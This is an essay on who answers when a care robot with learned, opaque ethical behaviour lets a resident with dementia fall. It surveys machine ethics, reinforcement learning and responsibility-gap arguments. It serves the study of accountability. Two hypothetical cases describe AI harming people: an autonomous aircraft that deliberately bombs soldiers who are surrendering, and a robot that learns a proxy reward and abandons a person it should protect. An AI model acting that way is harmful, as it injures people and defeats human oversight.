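# Accountability when a robot with learned, opaque ethical behaviour does wrong

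## What accountability asks of a robot that learned its ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. Researchers often call such a machine an artificial moral agent, though the term does not imply that blaming it would make sense. One way to build one is to program it to follow moral rules. Another draws on virtue ethics, a family of theories centred on character and practical wisdom. The robot learns much as a child does, by practising, being corrected and imitating good examples. What it learns may end up in a neural network as numerical weights adjusted during training, and nobody can simply read reasons off those weights. So when the robot does harm, people may know exactly what it did but not why. Accountability means that someone must explain what happened and bear the consequences, and it is not obvious how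 that can work without an explanation.

### A fall at night

In an invented case, a company builds a care robot and trains it on recordings of experienced carers in residential homes. The robot learns to back off when a resident refuses a wash or a helping arm, as good carers mostly do. But when a resident is too confused to see a danger, good carers stay close, coax, and offer the arm again. The robot seems to have learned this too, because on earlier nights it walked beside one such resident, a woman with dementia, despite her protests. One night she gets out of bed, waves the robot away and sets off for the bathroom alone. The robot lets her go, and she falls and breaks her hip.

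The engineers who examine the robot afterwards find the camera images, the sound of her voice and the commands that went to the motors, but no broken part. No one can tell whether the network classed her as lucid that night, whether she sounded like someone in the recordings whose carer gave in, or whether the dim light made the difference.

Many people might have to answer for the fall. The designers chose a neural network and decided what training would reward. A different firm supplied recordings of carers, who served as exemplars, the people whose conduct the robot imitates. Some of them may not have known this. The manufacturer sold the robot, the care home put it on the night shift, and a supervisor was on duty two corridors away. The robot itself, which was alone with her in the room, might also have to answer, or perhaps no one should.

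### What the family could demand

The word "responsible" covers several different things the woman's family could want. They could want someone to blame, or an apology from someone who owes one. Both involve moral responsibility, which means being a fitting target of praise or blame. A person can cause harm without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion without any reason to expect one. That person caused the explosion but may well not be to blame for it. The robot's step backwards and a training run months earlier were both causes of the fall in this limited sense.

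They could also want reasons. Answerability means owing others reasons for an action, whether or not one is to blame for it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) bases this duty on the position of the people the action affects. They may ask why it happened, and others may ask on their behalf if they cannot, which matters for a resident with dementia. The manager of the home could owe the family such an answer even if all the staff acted properly that night.

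*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Courts, parliaments and audit offices are forums, and an inspectorate could serve as one for the care home. Bovens insists on possible consequences because without them, a manager who sent the family a frank letter would only have given them information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone, may still be very good at getting people redress.

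"Accountability" has no settled meaning. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) applies Bovens's scheme to AI and treats accountability as a form of answerability. Many philosophers of blame, following Gary Watson, use the word for the moral demands and adverse treatment that go with blaming someone. Bovens's definition leaves blame out, which is an advantage when blame is in dispute.

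Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment. Under strict liability, a person owes compensation without proof of fault, so the family could receive a cheque and never learn why she fell. Novelli and colleagues cite strict liability as a case in which someone is accountable without being morally responsible. Conversely, a carer who cut corners in front of the camera may be morally to blame for what the robot learned from her, even if no one ever calls her to account.

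### Knowledge and control

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that praise and blame belong to voluntary actions. An action can fail to be voluntary through compulsion, where the cause lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. It can also fail to be voluntary through ignorance of the particular circumstances. Standard accounts of responsibility still start from the two corresponding conditions, that the agent had control over the action and knew what he or she was doing.

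Aristotle's list of things a person can be ignorant of includes what he is doing, whom he is acting on, and what instrument he is using, as when he mistakes a sharp spear for one with a button on its point. Coeckelbergh observes that philosophers often ignore the instrument, and he thinks it matters a great deal for machines that learn. Someone who relies on a system whose decisions nobody can follow does not sufficiently know her instrument, and to that extent does not know what she is doing. The same is true of the developers of a neural network, who know in general how it works but not why it reached a particular decision.

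Nearly everyone who might be blamed for what happened in the care home fits the two conditions poorly. The supervisor had no time to step in and no idea that the robot would give way. The designers controlled the robot's training but not what happened that night. The carers in the recordings controlled neither, and there are so many of them that it is hard to tell how much each contributed. As for the robot, Coeckelbergh explicitly assumes that machines lack the freedom and awareness that the conditions presuppose. Andreas Matthias named this worry the responsibility gap.

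However, ignorance does not always excuse wrongdoing. Aristotle noted that lawgivers punish people for ignorance they brought on themselves. They doubled the penalties for drunkenness because the man could have stayed sober, and they punished the careless because taking care was in their power. Philosophers now call this tracing. If a person lacked knowledge or control when they did wrong, one looks for an earlier act in which they had both.

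Philosophers disagree about how strict the test for that earlier act should be, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman hold that blame for an unwitting wrong must trace back to something the agent did while knowing it was wrong. William FitzPatrick and Alexander Guerrero set looser standards. FitzPatrick would blame people for their moral ignorance if they could reasonably have been expected to avoid it, and Guerrero argues that it is often blameworthy to act while merely unsure whether the act is wrong. The care robot's designers knew when they chose a neural network that its reasons would be very hard to read. On Rosen's standard, they are blameless unless they also believed it was wrong to sell such a robot, and presumably they did not. On the looser standards, they may be to blame, like Aristotle's drinker.

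### Virtue ethics in outline

The care robot acquired its behaviour differently from an ordinary faulty machine, in a way modelled on moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the example of someone who plainly needs help. A utilitarian will point out that helping maximises well-being, a deontologist that it follows a moral rule, and a virtue ethicist that it would be charitable or benevolent. All three can include rules, outcomes and character in their theories, but they disagree about which is basic.

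Ethical theories would guide a carer differently when a frail resident refuses help walking at two in the morning. A carer who followed rules would need one that applied, such as "honour refusals" or "never let a resident at risk of falling walk alone", and a way to choose when the two conflict. A carer who judged by outcomes would weigh the chance of a broken hip against the distress of unwanted help. A virtue ethicist would ask what a kind and sensible carer would do for this woman that night.

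A virtue, on this view, is a settled trait of character that goes deeper than a habit such as drinking tea. It shapes what a person notices and feels as well as what she does. People acquire virtues by practice. Aristotle, in Book II of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, compares this to learning a craft. People become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre, and they become just by doing just acts. He adds that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, which matters to anyone training a robot.

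Each virtue also lies between two ways of going wrong, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. This "mean" depends on the person and is not an arithmetical average. If ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two pounds too little, the trainer does not order six for everybody, since six would be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. Likewise, a carer's respect for a resident's wishes lies between bullying and abandonment, at a point that depends on the resident.

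Finding that point takes practical wisdom, the learned ability to see what a given situation calls for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it by comparing a virtuous adult with a nice child. Both mean well, but the child gets things wrong because he does not yet know what really helps people or which features of a situation matter most. Such knowledge comes with experience. Virtue ethicists therefore doubted that anyone could write ethics down as a code that a person without virtue could apply correctly. This is why exemplars are important. Linda Zagzebski even holds that people have no criteria for goodness until they have picked out some good people to admire.

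### Reasons that no one can give

This resembles machine learning, and Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, argue that the two belong together. They argue that practical wisdom comes only from experience, so no one can program it in, but a machine can gain experience by trial and error and can imitate exemplars. They mention a robot in a home for the elderly, which ought to be gentle as well as dutiful. The idea has since moved closer to practice. In 2026 the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom pointed to the "character training" that Anthropic gives its language model Claude. The company wants the model to understand its aims well enough to work out for itself any rules the company might have written.

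Berberich and Diepold note in *The Virtuous Machine* that a deontologist can justify an action by citing the principle that guided her, and a consequentialist by explaining why it had the best consequences. A machine built on virtue ethics would have to show how experience formed the virtues behind its action. They grant that giving reasons is already difficult in virtue ethics, where reasons exist but are hard to codify. A neural network adds to the difficulty because it is almost impossible to extract understandable reasons from so many weights. They conclude that an agent that cannot give reasons cannot take responsibility, a concept on which insurance and the justice system depend.

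They call this problem the most pressing challenge for moral machines and insist that someone has to take responsibility when a machine does harm, but they do not say who. Their earlier example of a self-driving car that crosses a red light after a very long wait also raises the question of responsibility, which they expressly set aside.

Their argument fails to separate lacking a code from being unable to give reasons, and the care-home case shows the difference. An experienced carer who had let the woman go could probably say why: she seemed clear-headed, and the last attempt to hold her had frightened her. No code contains that reason, yet the family could hear it, question it and reject it. Virtue ethics also asks for more than correct behaviour. Aristotle says that a person acts justly or temperately only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a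 firm character. The robot also acts without a code, but it cannot explain its actions as a virtuous person could. Most of the problem therefore comes from the network, and little of it from virtue ethics. If a robot learned to maximise good outcomes with the same kind of network, the family would understand its actions no better, and Berberich and Diepold themselves accept that the challenge extends to moral machines of any other kind.

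It is also unclear whether the missing reasons are the robot's or those of the people responsible for it. Coeckelbergh thinks that only human beings can really explain themselves to one another. If he is right, the robot's inability to explain itself matters chiefly because it leaves the designer and the manager with nothing to tell the family. He asks for systems transparent enough that a person can pick out what someone else needs to know, rather than for a complete chain of causes, which people rarely give each other anyway. The two works also disagree about what European law already guarantees. According to Berberich and Diepold, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation codified a right to explanation in 2018. Coeckelbergh finds in it only a right to information, for instance that an AI is in use and what it does.

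There are six competing views on how to handle such cases. Some philosophers think no one can justly be blamed for the fall in the care home. Others reply that the people who made, trained and used the robot remain responsible, even if they could foresee little of what happened that night. A third view is that the robot itself can bear responsibility. Others would have kept this robot off the ward because they think a robot should act only on reasons it can state. A more practical view is that the woman should receive compensation without anyone having to prove blame. Finally, some would decide before the robot's first shift who must answer for it and what records it must keep.

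## How ethical behaviour is trained into a robot and why its reasons are hard to read

Which of these views is right depends partly on how a robot learns to behave well and what remains in it after training. Most attempts to build virtue-like behaviour use reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. The robot starts in some state, such as facing a resident who stands by her bed with one arm raised. It takes an action, the state changes, and it receives a number as its reward. Over many trials, an algorithm adjusts the robot's policy, the mapping from states to actions, so that the robot collects more reward. The finished robot acts on the policy alone, and it need not contain any record of the rewards that shaped the policy or of why anyone thought they were the right ones.

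### Thanks and complaints as rewards

Someone has to decide what earns a reward. Berberich and Diepold suggest that a machine could learn partly from how people react to it. Their example is giving up a seat on the bus to an elderly woman, whose thanks make the act more likely next time. A care robot trained this way might gain a point when a resident thanks it and lose one when she complains. But a confused resident who wants to be left alone will thank the robot for leaving, which rewards it even if she needs care.

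Practice is also dangerous, because a robot that learns by trial and error has to try new things, and some of them would hurt frail people. Dangerous situations are rare too, so the robot could work for years without meeting enough of them to learn from. Berberich and Diepold think realistic simulations may be the best solution to these problems. However, a simulated fall is not quite like a real one, and a policy can fail when the world differs from its training conditions.

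In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) point out that reasons normally come in different kinds. A person deciding whether to go for a run, for example, can distinguish the benefit to their health from the discomfort. A standard reward adds such reasons up into a single number, which makes a robot's reasons harder to read. If stepping back from a resident has a reward of 0.3, that could be 1 for respecting her wishes minus 0.7 for the risk of a fall, or it could be 0.3 for saving time. The robot learns the same thing in both cases. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that such an agent can offer no real justification for what it did beyond having maximised its reward.

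### Working backwards from good carers

It would be very hard to write down a reward for good care. Abbeel and Ng (2004) make this point about driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They can drive competently, but they doubt that they could say exactly how a good driver trades off speed, following distance and distance from the kerb. Because demonstrating a task is easier, inverse reinforcement learning observes the behaviour of someone who does it well and infers a reward that would explain that behaviour. The machine then trains on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

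Abbeel and Ng's method begins with a list of features, which are measurable aspects of a situation that might matter. For a carer, these could include whether the resident is steady, whether she is distressed and whether someone is within reach. The method assumes that the exemplar's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate from the recordings how much of each feature the exemplar accumulates on average, and do the same for an arbitrary starting policy.
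2. Find the weights under which the exemplar beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Train a new policy to do as well as possible under those weights, and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat until no choice of weights puts the exemplar more than a small margin ahead of the whole collection.

Abbeel and Ng prove that this process ends and yields a policy that performs almost as well as the exemplar by the exemplar's own unknown standard, provided the listed features capture that standard. The method often does not identify the standard, and the proof does not require it to. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, had already studied the full set of rewards that would make a given policy the best one, and there are usually many.

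Suppose the carers in the care home recordings step back whenever a lucid resident refuses help. A reward for respecting the resident's wishes would explain this, but so would a reward for avoiding a struggle or for getting to the next room sooner. If the recordings contain only cases in which all three rewards lead to the same action, they can't show which one the carers had in mind. When a confused woman waves the robot away at night, the three no longer lead to the same action, but by then the robot has already learned one of them, or some mixture.

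The guarantee also applies only to average behaviour. A policy could match the carers on average over a thousand nights and still do something on one of them that no carer would have done. One version of the method chooses at random among several policies at the start of each run, so a random choice could be part of the explanation for what the robot did on a given night. In another version, the designer tests the candidate policies and picks an acceptable one, so there is at least a person who can explain the choice.

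Someone must also choose the exemplars. Berberich and Diepold consider the heroes of Plutarch and the lives of saints, but conclude that there are too few such records and that the situations they describe are too unlike ours. They would rather collect the behaviour of many ordinary people in set situations, and they expect people to behave better than usual because they know they are being recorded. This could mislead a care robot. Carers on camera may be unusually patient with refusals because they have time, which they seldom have on a night shift.

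Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that behaviour learned by imitation often cannot be explained in terms of ethical principles. They address this by fixing a list of named values in advance, then learning separately what each value means in practice and how much weight each person gives it. A care robot built this way could at least show that it had put autonomy ahead of safety. They tested the method in two simulations, one about firefighting and one about choosing a route through a road network modelled on Shanghai. They describe their approach as consequentialist, so learning from examples does not make it a form of virtue ethics.

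### Courage, generosity and honesty on five islands

In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, the philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2022) describes agents he built to learn virtues without starting from human exemplars. In his simulation, BridgeWorld, 100 agents live on a central island and cross bridges each day to look for food on four others, only one of which has food at a time. On each outward crossing, an agent has a one in ten chance of falling into the water, where it drowns unless another agent rescues it. An agent is safer if it ignores a drowning neighbour, but it may later need rescuing itself. This can lead to a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone suffers because each looks after only its own interests.

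Each agent has three virtues, each represented by a number between −1 and +1. Courage runs from cowardice to recklessness, generosity from selfishness to selflessness, and honesty from deceitfulness to truthfulness. When someone falls into the water, the simulation draws a random number for the strength of the current. An agent attempts a rescue only if its courage is higher than that number, and if the attempt fails, both agents die. Similarly, generosity determines whether an agent gives food to a beggar, and honesty determines whether it tells others truthfully where the food is.

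Stenseke gives each agent an aim, which stands in for Aristotle's idea of flourishing. The agents learn by adjusting a virtue by a small step, depending on whether their last action served that aim. Selfish agents aim at their own survival, others aim to win praise from their neighbours and avoid blame, and a third group mixes selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, an agent can also learn from exemplars by comparing itself with another agent that has the same aim and copying its three numbers if it has been more successful. New agents replace the dead and mostly inherit the average of two parents' virtues.

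Stenseke ran each version ten times for 1,000 simulated days. The table gives the average death rates on his scale, where lower is better.

| Aim of the agents | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 2.452 | – |
| Selfish | 3.037 | 4.076 |
| Praise and blame | 2.218 | 2.286 |
| Selfish and selfless mixed | 1.843 | 1.803 |

Agents that learned from praise and blame did only slightly better than agents that learned nothing. According to Stenseke, praise encouraged them to attempt reckless rescues and give away food they needed. A care robot trained on thanks and complaints could develop similar problems. Copying exemplars helped a little when the aim was good but did a lot of harm when it was selfish, because the most successful selfish agent is a bad model. In both cases, Stenseke had decided what counted as success.

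BridgeWorld also shows that learned virtue can be easy to explain. If one agent lets another drown, an investigator can explain it completely from two numbers, such as a courage of −0.2 and a current of 0.1. With a log of the run, she could also trace how the agent's courage fell to −0.2. This is possible because each agent has only three numbers and each kind of situation involves only one virtue. Stenseke acknowledges that he leaves out conflicts between virtues. The care robot faced such a conflict, between respecting the woman's wishes and keeping her safe.

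### Pulling a policy towards a role model

Affinity-based reinforcement learning keeps the ordinary reward but adds a penalty for straying from what a good agent would do. Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, recommended it as a way to teach virtues, which they think developers can define separately for each application. A search-and-rescue robot, for instance, would be brave if it found the right balance between risk and caution. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, give the quantity that training maximises as

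J = E[R] − λL

Here E[R] is the average reward the policy receives. L is the mean squared distance between the policy's probabilities of choosing each action and those a role model would have, which are called the "virtue prior". The number λ sets how heavily L counts.

Suppose a care robot must choose between waiting with a hesitant resident and moving on to the next room. Waiting earns 0 and moving on earns 1, because the home wants the round finished. The designers think that a good carer would wait nine times out of ten, so the prior puts 0.9 on waiting and 0.1 on moving on. If p is the trained probability of waiting, the expected reward is 1 − p. Both probabilities miss the prior by the same amount, so L is simply (p − 0.9)². Training therefore maximises

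J = (1 − p) − λ(p − 0.9)²

The maximum lies where the slope, −1 − 2λ(p − 0.9), is zero. This gives

p = 0.9 − 1/(2λ)

The robot waits with probability 0.4 at λ = 1 and 0.8 at λ = 5. It never waits when λ is below about 0.56. Doubling the reward for moving on and retraining the robot at λ = 5 would also lower the probability of waiting, from 0.8 to 0.7. A person with the firm character Aristotle describes would presumably not become less patient because the home had raised the bonus for speed.

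People chose the prior, the reward and λ, and can answer questions about them, but the trained policy contains only the result of those choices. A different team might believe that a good carer always waits, set the prior to 1 and choose λ = 2.5, and their robot would also wait with probability 0.8. Nobody could tell the two robots apart by examining their policies. Neither policy contains the reason that a hesitant person deserves patience. When either robot moves on instead of waiting, there may be no explanation for that occasion beyond its one-in-five chance of doing so.

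Maree (2023) presented the method in a doctoral dissertation as a way to make learned behaviour easier to understand, in response to the growing opacity of reinforcement learning. It succeeds in one respect, since anyone who knows the prior knows which behaviour the designers meant the robot to favour. This helps explain the robot's general tendency, but the woman's family wants to know why it acted as it did on one particular night.

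Researchers have tried the method mostly in games and other small simulations. In *Exploring Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning for Designing Artificial Virtuous Agents in Stochastic Environments*, Vishwanath and Omlin (2024) used a setting based on *Papers, Please*, a computer game about an immigration officer who can take bribes to feed a family. The agent became more honest as λ rose, as expected from the formula. Ghasemi and Crowley call this a major step, but note that the study used a single agent in a highly simplified world and that the results were sensitive to the choice of λ and the prior. In December 2025 they still described virtue ethics as a "research frontier" for reinforcement learning.

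The newest test, in Vishwanath and Omlin's *Fog of Love* (2026), is more complicated. It adapts a board game about a couple, in which two players choose between options that raise or lower traits such as gentleness and sincerity. Agents trained on reward alone reached 39 per cent of their goals. When the researchers gave each agent a pull towards one trait, the agents reached 98 or 99 per cent of the goals for that trait and around 60 per cent overall. Cooperation needed a far stronger pull, with λ, the strength of the pull, at 1,000 instead of 5. The agents then met the shared goal 95 per cent of the time, up from 8 per cent, but their average reward fell from about 30 to −8. The researchers found both values of λ by experiment, because nobody could have worked them out from a theory of virtue.

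"Virtue" has a rather limited meaning in this game. The game assigns trait goals at random, and these can be negative, so an agent with a pull towards sincerity may have the goal of being insincere. Vishwanath and Omlin stress that these are virtues only in a functional sense and differ from human ones. They add that current AI cannot reflect on whether it is using its virtues properly, and they leave that judgement to its makers.

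### What robots use now

Many of the most capable robots of 2025 and 2026 instead use vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and produce movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, is one example. Developers usually start with a network already trained on huge amounts of text and images, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person at the controls. This resembles learning from exemplars, but the operators demonstrate tasks such as folding a shirt or packing a box and are not selected for their character, so calling the result a virtue is an interpretation.

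Feedback can be even less deliberate than this. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simulated robot arm that learned to move objects around obstacles, using signals decoded from a person's brain as its reward. It did about as well as an arm trained on a detailed hand-written reward. The experiment did not involve ethics, but if someone trained a care robot this way, the people whose brain signals it learned from might never have decided what to teach it.

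Some developers also give their systems written principles, often called a constitution. In its 2024 AutoRT project, Google DeepMind used a language model to propose tasks for robots and gave it a "robot constitution" partly inspired by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. This constitution consisted of rules, such as avoiding tasks that involve people or sharp objects, so it was closer to deontology than to virtue ethics. Anthropic, by contrast, writes in its constitution for Claude that it hopes the model will be a good, wise and virtuous agent. However, Anthropic did not design Claude's character training for physical tasks such as lifting people out of bed.

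*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a "Constitution for the Virtuous Agent" drawn directly from the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Under it, an AI assistant should deliberate about what is fitting in context, prefer choice to obedience, and give reasons when it refuses or corrects someone. Helping people is commendable only so far as it helps the assistant exercise its own virtues, which is an odd standard for a robot meant to care for people.

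A written constitution is easier to read than a set of weights, and the family could ask why it was written as it was. But training a robot on a text does not mean that the text caused any particular action. A robot might cite the article on respecting refusals when it in fact acted as it did because the light was dim. Training also raises the question of whose ends the robot serves. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that present systems mostly have ends that people assigned to them, such as helpfulness and safety, and that stable dispositions can be vicious as well as virtuous. On this view Aristotle provides "a theory of formation, not a ready-made objective function", so builders who borrow his account of habit still have to decide what ends the habits should serve.

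### Weights, later learning and virtues without a code

The engineers who examine the care robot after the fall could face three obstacles. One is technical, because a network spreads what it has learned over an enormous number of weights. There may be no single weight that stands for "she is confused", and each weight can play a small part in many decisions. Stenseke warns that an agent with a large enough network might be as impenetrable as a human brain. This obstacle may shrink as researchers get better at identifying what a network represents.

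Learning after the sale causes a different problem. Vishwanath and colleagues count lifelong learning in favour of virtue ethics, since a virtuous person tries to do better next time. But if the care robot kept adjusting its weights at work, the policy that the engineers examine on Thursday may differ from the one that let the woman go on Tuesday. It would also learn from residents and night staff who never thought of themselves as training it. The manufacturer could avoid this by fixing the weights before delivery, though the robot could then no longer adapt its policy to a particular resident. It could also save a copy of the weights after every change, but neither step would make the weights easier to read.

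The remaining obstacle is that virtue ethics has no code to check the robot's reasons against. Suppose the engineers had the right copy of the network, could read it perfectly, and found that it had given more weight to the woman's firm voice than to her history of confusion. The family would still want to know whether that was a mistake. A prior of 0.9 is someone's judgment about what good carers do, expressed as a number. Ghasemi and Crowley add that ideas such as dignity vary between communities, and want researchers to state openly which values their tests assume. Human carers have no complete code either, and inspectors judge them by asking what a competent carer would have done. Inspectors could judge the robot the same way and conclude that it should have stayed with her, even without learning why it left.

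## The view that no one can justly be blamed

The most pessimistic view is that the family is looking for a culprit who does not exist. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reached it by asking how people share out responsibility for ordinary machines, and why this stops working when a machine learns. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which for Matthias includes knowing the relevant facts.
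2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through an operating manual, which sets out what the machine will do.
3. A machine that rewrites its own rules in use will do things that no manual could have listed, so neither its maker nor its operator controls them.
4. The machine is not a fitting target of blame either.
5. Therefore, when such a machine does harm because of what it has learned, there may be no one whom it is just to hold responsible.

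Common knowledge can serve as the manual. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so a man who burns his house down with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because people do not expect candles to explode. Sometimes neither the user nor the maker is responsible. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the cost.

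### A robot dog that learns to gallop

One of Matthias's examples is based on AIBO, a robot dog that Sony had sold since 1999. AIBO could learn words and, in experiments, new ways of walking. Matthias imagines an advanced version that keeps adjusting its gait to improve its performance. It learns that galloping makes its battery last longer, because there is less friction with the floor. One day it runs around the apartment, collides with a small child and injures him.

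The manufacturer never programmed the robot dog to gallop, and it only walked when the parents switched it on. Nothing in the dog is broken, since it was meant to learn a more efficient gait. Matthias suggests that perhaps no one is responsible.

Matthias argues that the manufacturer could not have removed every fault before selling the dog, because the dog goes on learning by trial and error in use. Errors are part of this method rather than product defects, and a designer who ruled them all out would also stop the learning. He gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. Its manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but the lift could still leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour.

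This is right, but it shows only that some errors are unavoidable. Engineers could let the dog experiment with its gait and still limit its speed indoors. And if the care robot stopped learning before delivery, its maker could have tested the finished policy for as long as it liked. Matthias would reply that no one can read a network's weights, so the maker can judge the robot only by its test results and may still not know how it will treat a confused woman in dim light. But more testing should reduce this ignorance.

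Matthias also has to explain why deciding to use such a machine does not make someone responsible. He concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without proper warnings. But he thinks society cannot do without learning machines, because simpler ones cannot explore planets, control traffic or diagnose diseases. That argument is much harder to make for a care home at night, where the alternative to the robot may be a second carer. Those who think that people remain responsible emphasise the choice to use the robot.

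### Weapons that choose their targets

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. He also argued at length that a machine cannot be blamed, which Matthias had largely assumed. In his example, an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome.

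The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. In any case, they have less control over its decisions the more it decides for itself, and Sparrow compares the programmers to the parents of grown children. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out, but the order did not determine whom it would attack. To hold the machine responsible, people would have to be able to punish it, so it would have to be able to suffer. Its suffering would also have to matter to them, so that they would feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. But such a machine would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would put another person at risk.

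Sparrow's closest human comparison is to child soldiers. They make their own decisions in battle, so the adults who send them do not fully control what they do, but the children are too young to be held responsible.

Matthias thinks the world will have to live with learning machines, but Sparrow concludes that using them as weapons is always unethical. He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. The woman's family has a similar claim. However, care homes have no rule that someone must be responsible for every injury, and frail people do fall without anyone having done wrong.

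Sparrow's argument may not cover the care robot. He accepts that an officer who uses a merely unpredictable weapon is much like one who fires long-range artillery. The artillery officer knows that some shells will land in the wrong place and takes responsibility for this by giving the order. For Sparrow, the responsibility gap arises only when a machine really chooses for itself, in pursuit of ends that are in some sense its own. The care robot is hard to predict, but its ends came from the people who trained it. There may be no one to blame for the fall by Matthias's standard, but under Sparrow's, the manager who put the robot on the night shift seems responsible in much the same way as the artillery officer.

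### The wish to see someone punished

Suppose an insurer pays for the woman's operation and her family still wants someone to go to prison. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that compensation is easier to arrange than punishment. A legislature can make companies pay without proof of fault or set up an insurance fund, but punishment has to go to someone who deserves it. By the standard Danaher adopts, that person must have intended the harm or been at least reckless or grossly negligent.

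Danaher argues that people who suffer harm tend to look for a culprit, and that robots will cause more harm as they do more work. But robots probably lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and their makers often neither intended nor recklessly ignored what the robots learned to do. Even if the makers deserve some blame, it is divided among a large team and does not match the gravity of the harm. People will therefore want retribution that no one deserves, which Danaher calls the retribution gap.

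A believer in retribution could object that if no one deserves punishment, no one is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, but the gap he has in mind is between the punishment people want and what justice allows. He worries that when people cannot have that punishment, they may lose trust in the courts or pick a scapegoat. In the care home, the supervisor is the obvious scapegoat because she was in the building.

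One way to close the gap would be to make executives answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher thinks this could be unfair too. He cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Americans executed for his troops' atrocities, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know what his troops were doing.

Makers could also steer blame towards the machine. Danaher cites studies suggesting that people blame a robot more if it looks human and explains its actions less. He points out that makers may already want care robots to look human, to put the people receiving care at ease.

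### Four gaps in one care home

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four gaps. The table applies their distinctions to the fall.

| Gap | What is missing | Does the fall open it? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Yes, if everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions and reasons to one another | Yes |
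| Public accountability | An explanation that a public body owes to a public forum | Only if a public body is involved |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Probably, before the robot's first shift |

What they call moral accountability is close to answerability. Their example is a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system and cannot give a patient the reasons for the diagnosis. Similarly, the manager of the care home can tell the family why the home bought the robot, but not why the robot let the woman go.

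Santoni de Sio and Mecacci understand public accountability as Bovens does, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, but apply it only to public agents. If the home is private, no gap in public accountability arises, though an inspector can still question the manager. If a local council runs the home and the manufacturer keeps its training data secret, the council may be unable to explain its own service to the public.

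Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm. People may not realise that they have this duty, or they may know it and lack the skill or the will to act on it. The firm that supplied the recordings may never have thought that it had duties to residents. The supervisor may have known that she should watch the robot, but perhaps no one taught her when to overrule it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject Matthias's pessimism, which they call fatalism. They point out that large organisations caused harms without culprits long before machines could learn. They think better design of the technology and the institutions around it could narrow all four gaps, but they agree that some gaps in culpability are unavoidable and acceptable.

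### A reason as well as a prediction

Matthias's robot dog is unpredictable. Nobody foresaw the gallop, but an engineer could easily explain to the parents afterwards that it saves the battery. The care robot could be fairly predictable and still be hard to explain. Engineers might find that it backs away nine times in ten when someone refuses, yet not know what it was responding to that night.

The missing reason matters especially for a robot supposed to have learned virtue because, as Aristotle held, acting well depends partly on one's reasons. A human carer who let the woman go because the woman seemed lucid made a mistake that a good carer could make, but one who did it to get to the next room was neglectful. Without a reason, the family cannot tell which case the robot's behaviour resembled, and the designers do not know what to correct.

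Learned virtue also makes the operating manual in Matthias's second premise less useful. An ordinary manual lets people tell normal operation from a malfunction, and so decide whether the operator or the maker is responsible. The manual for a robot without a written ethical code might say only that the robot will respond as a good carer would. The home cannot predict much from that, and deciding whether the robot malfunctioned when it let the woman go requires a moral judgment.

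But if an inspector decides that a good carer would have stayed, the robot did not do what its maker promised in the manual. The maker should then be responsible, by the rule that applied to the exploding candle. Matthias could reply that errors are part of learning, but only if the robot was still learning.

### The Accountability Horizon

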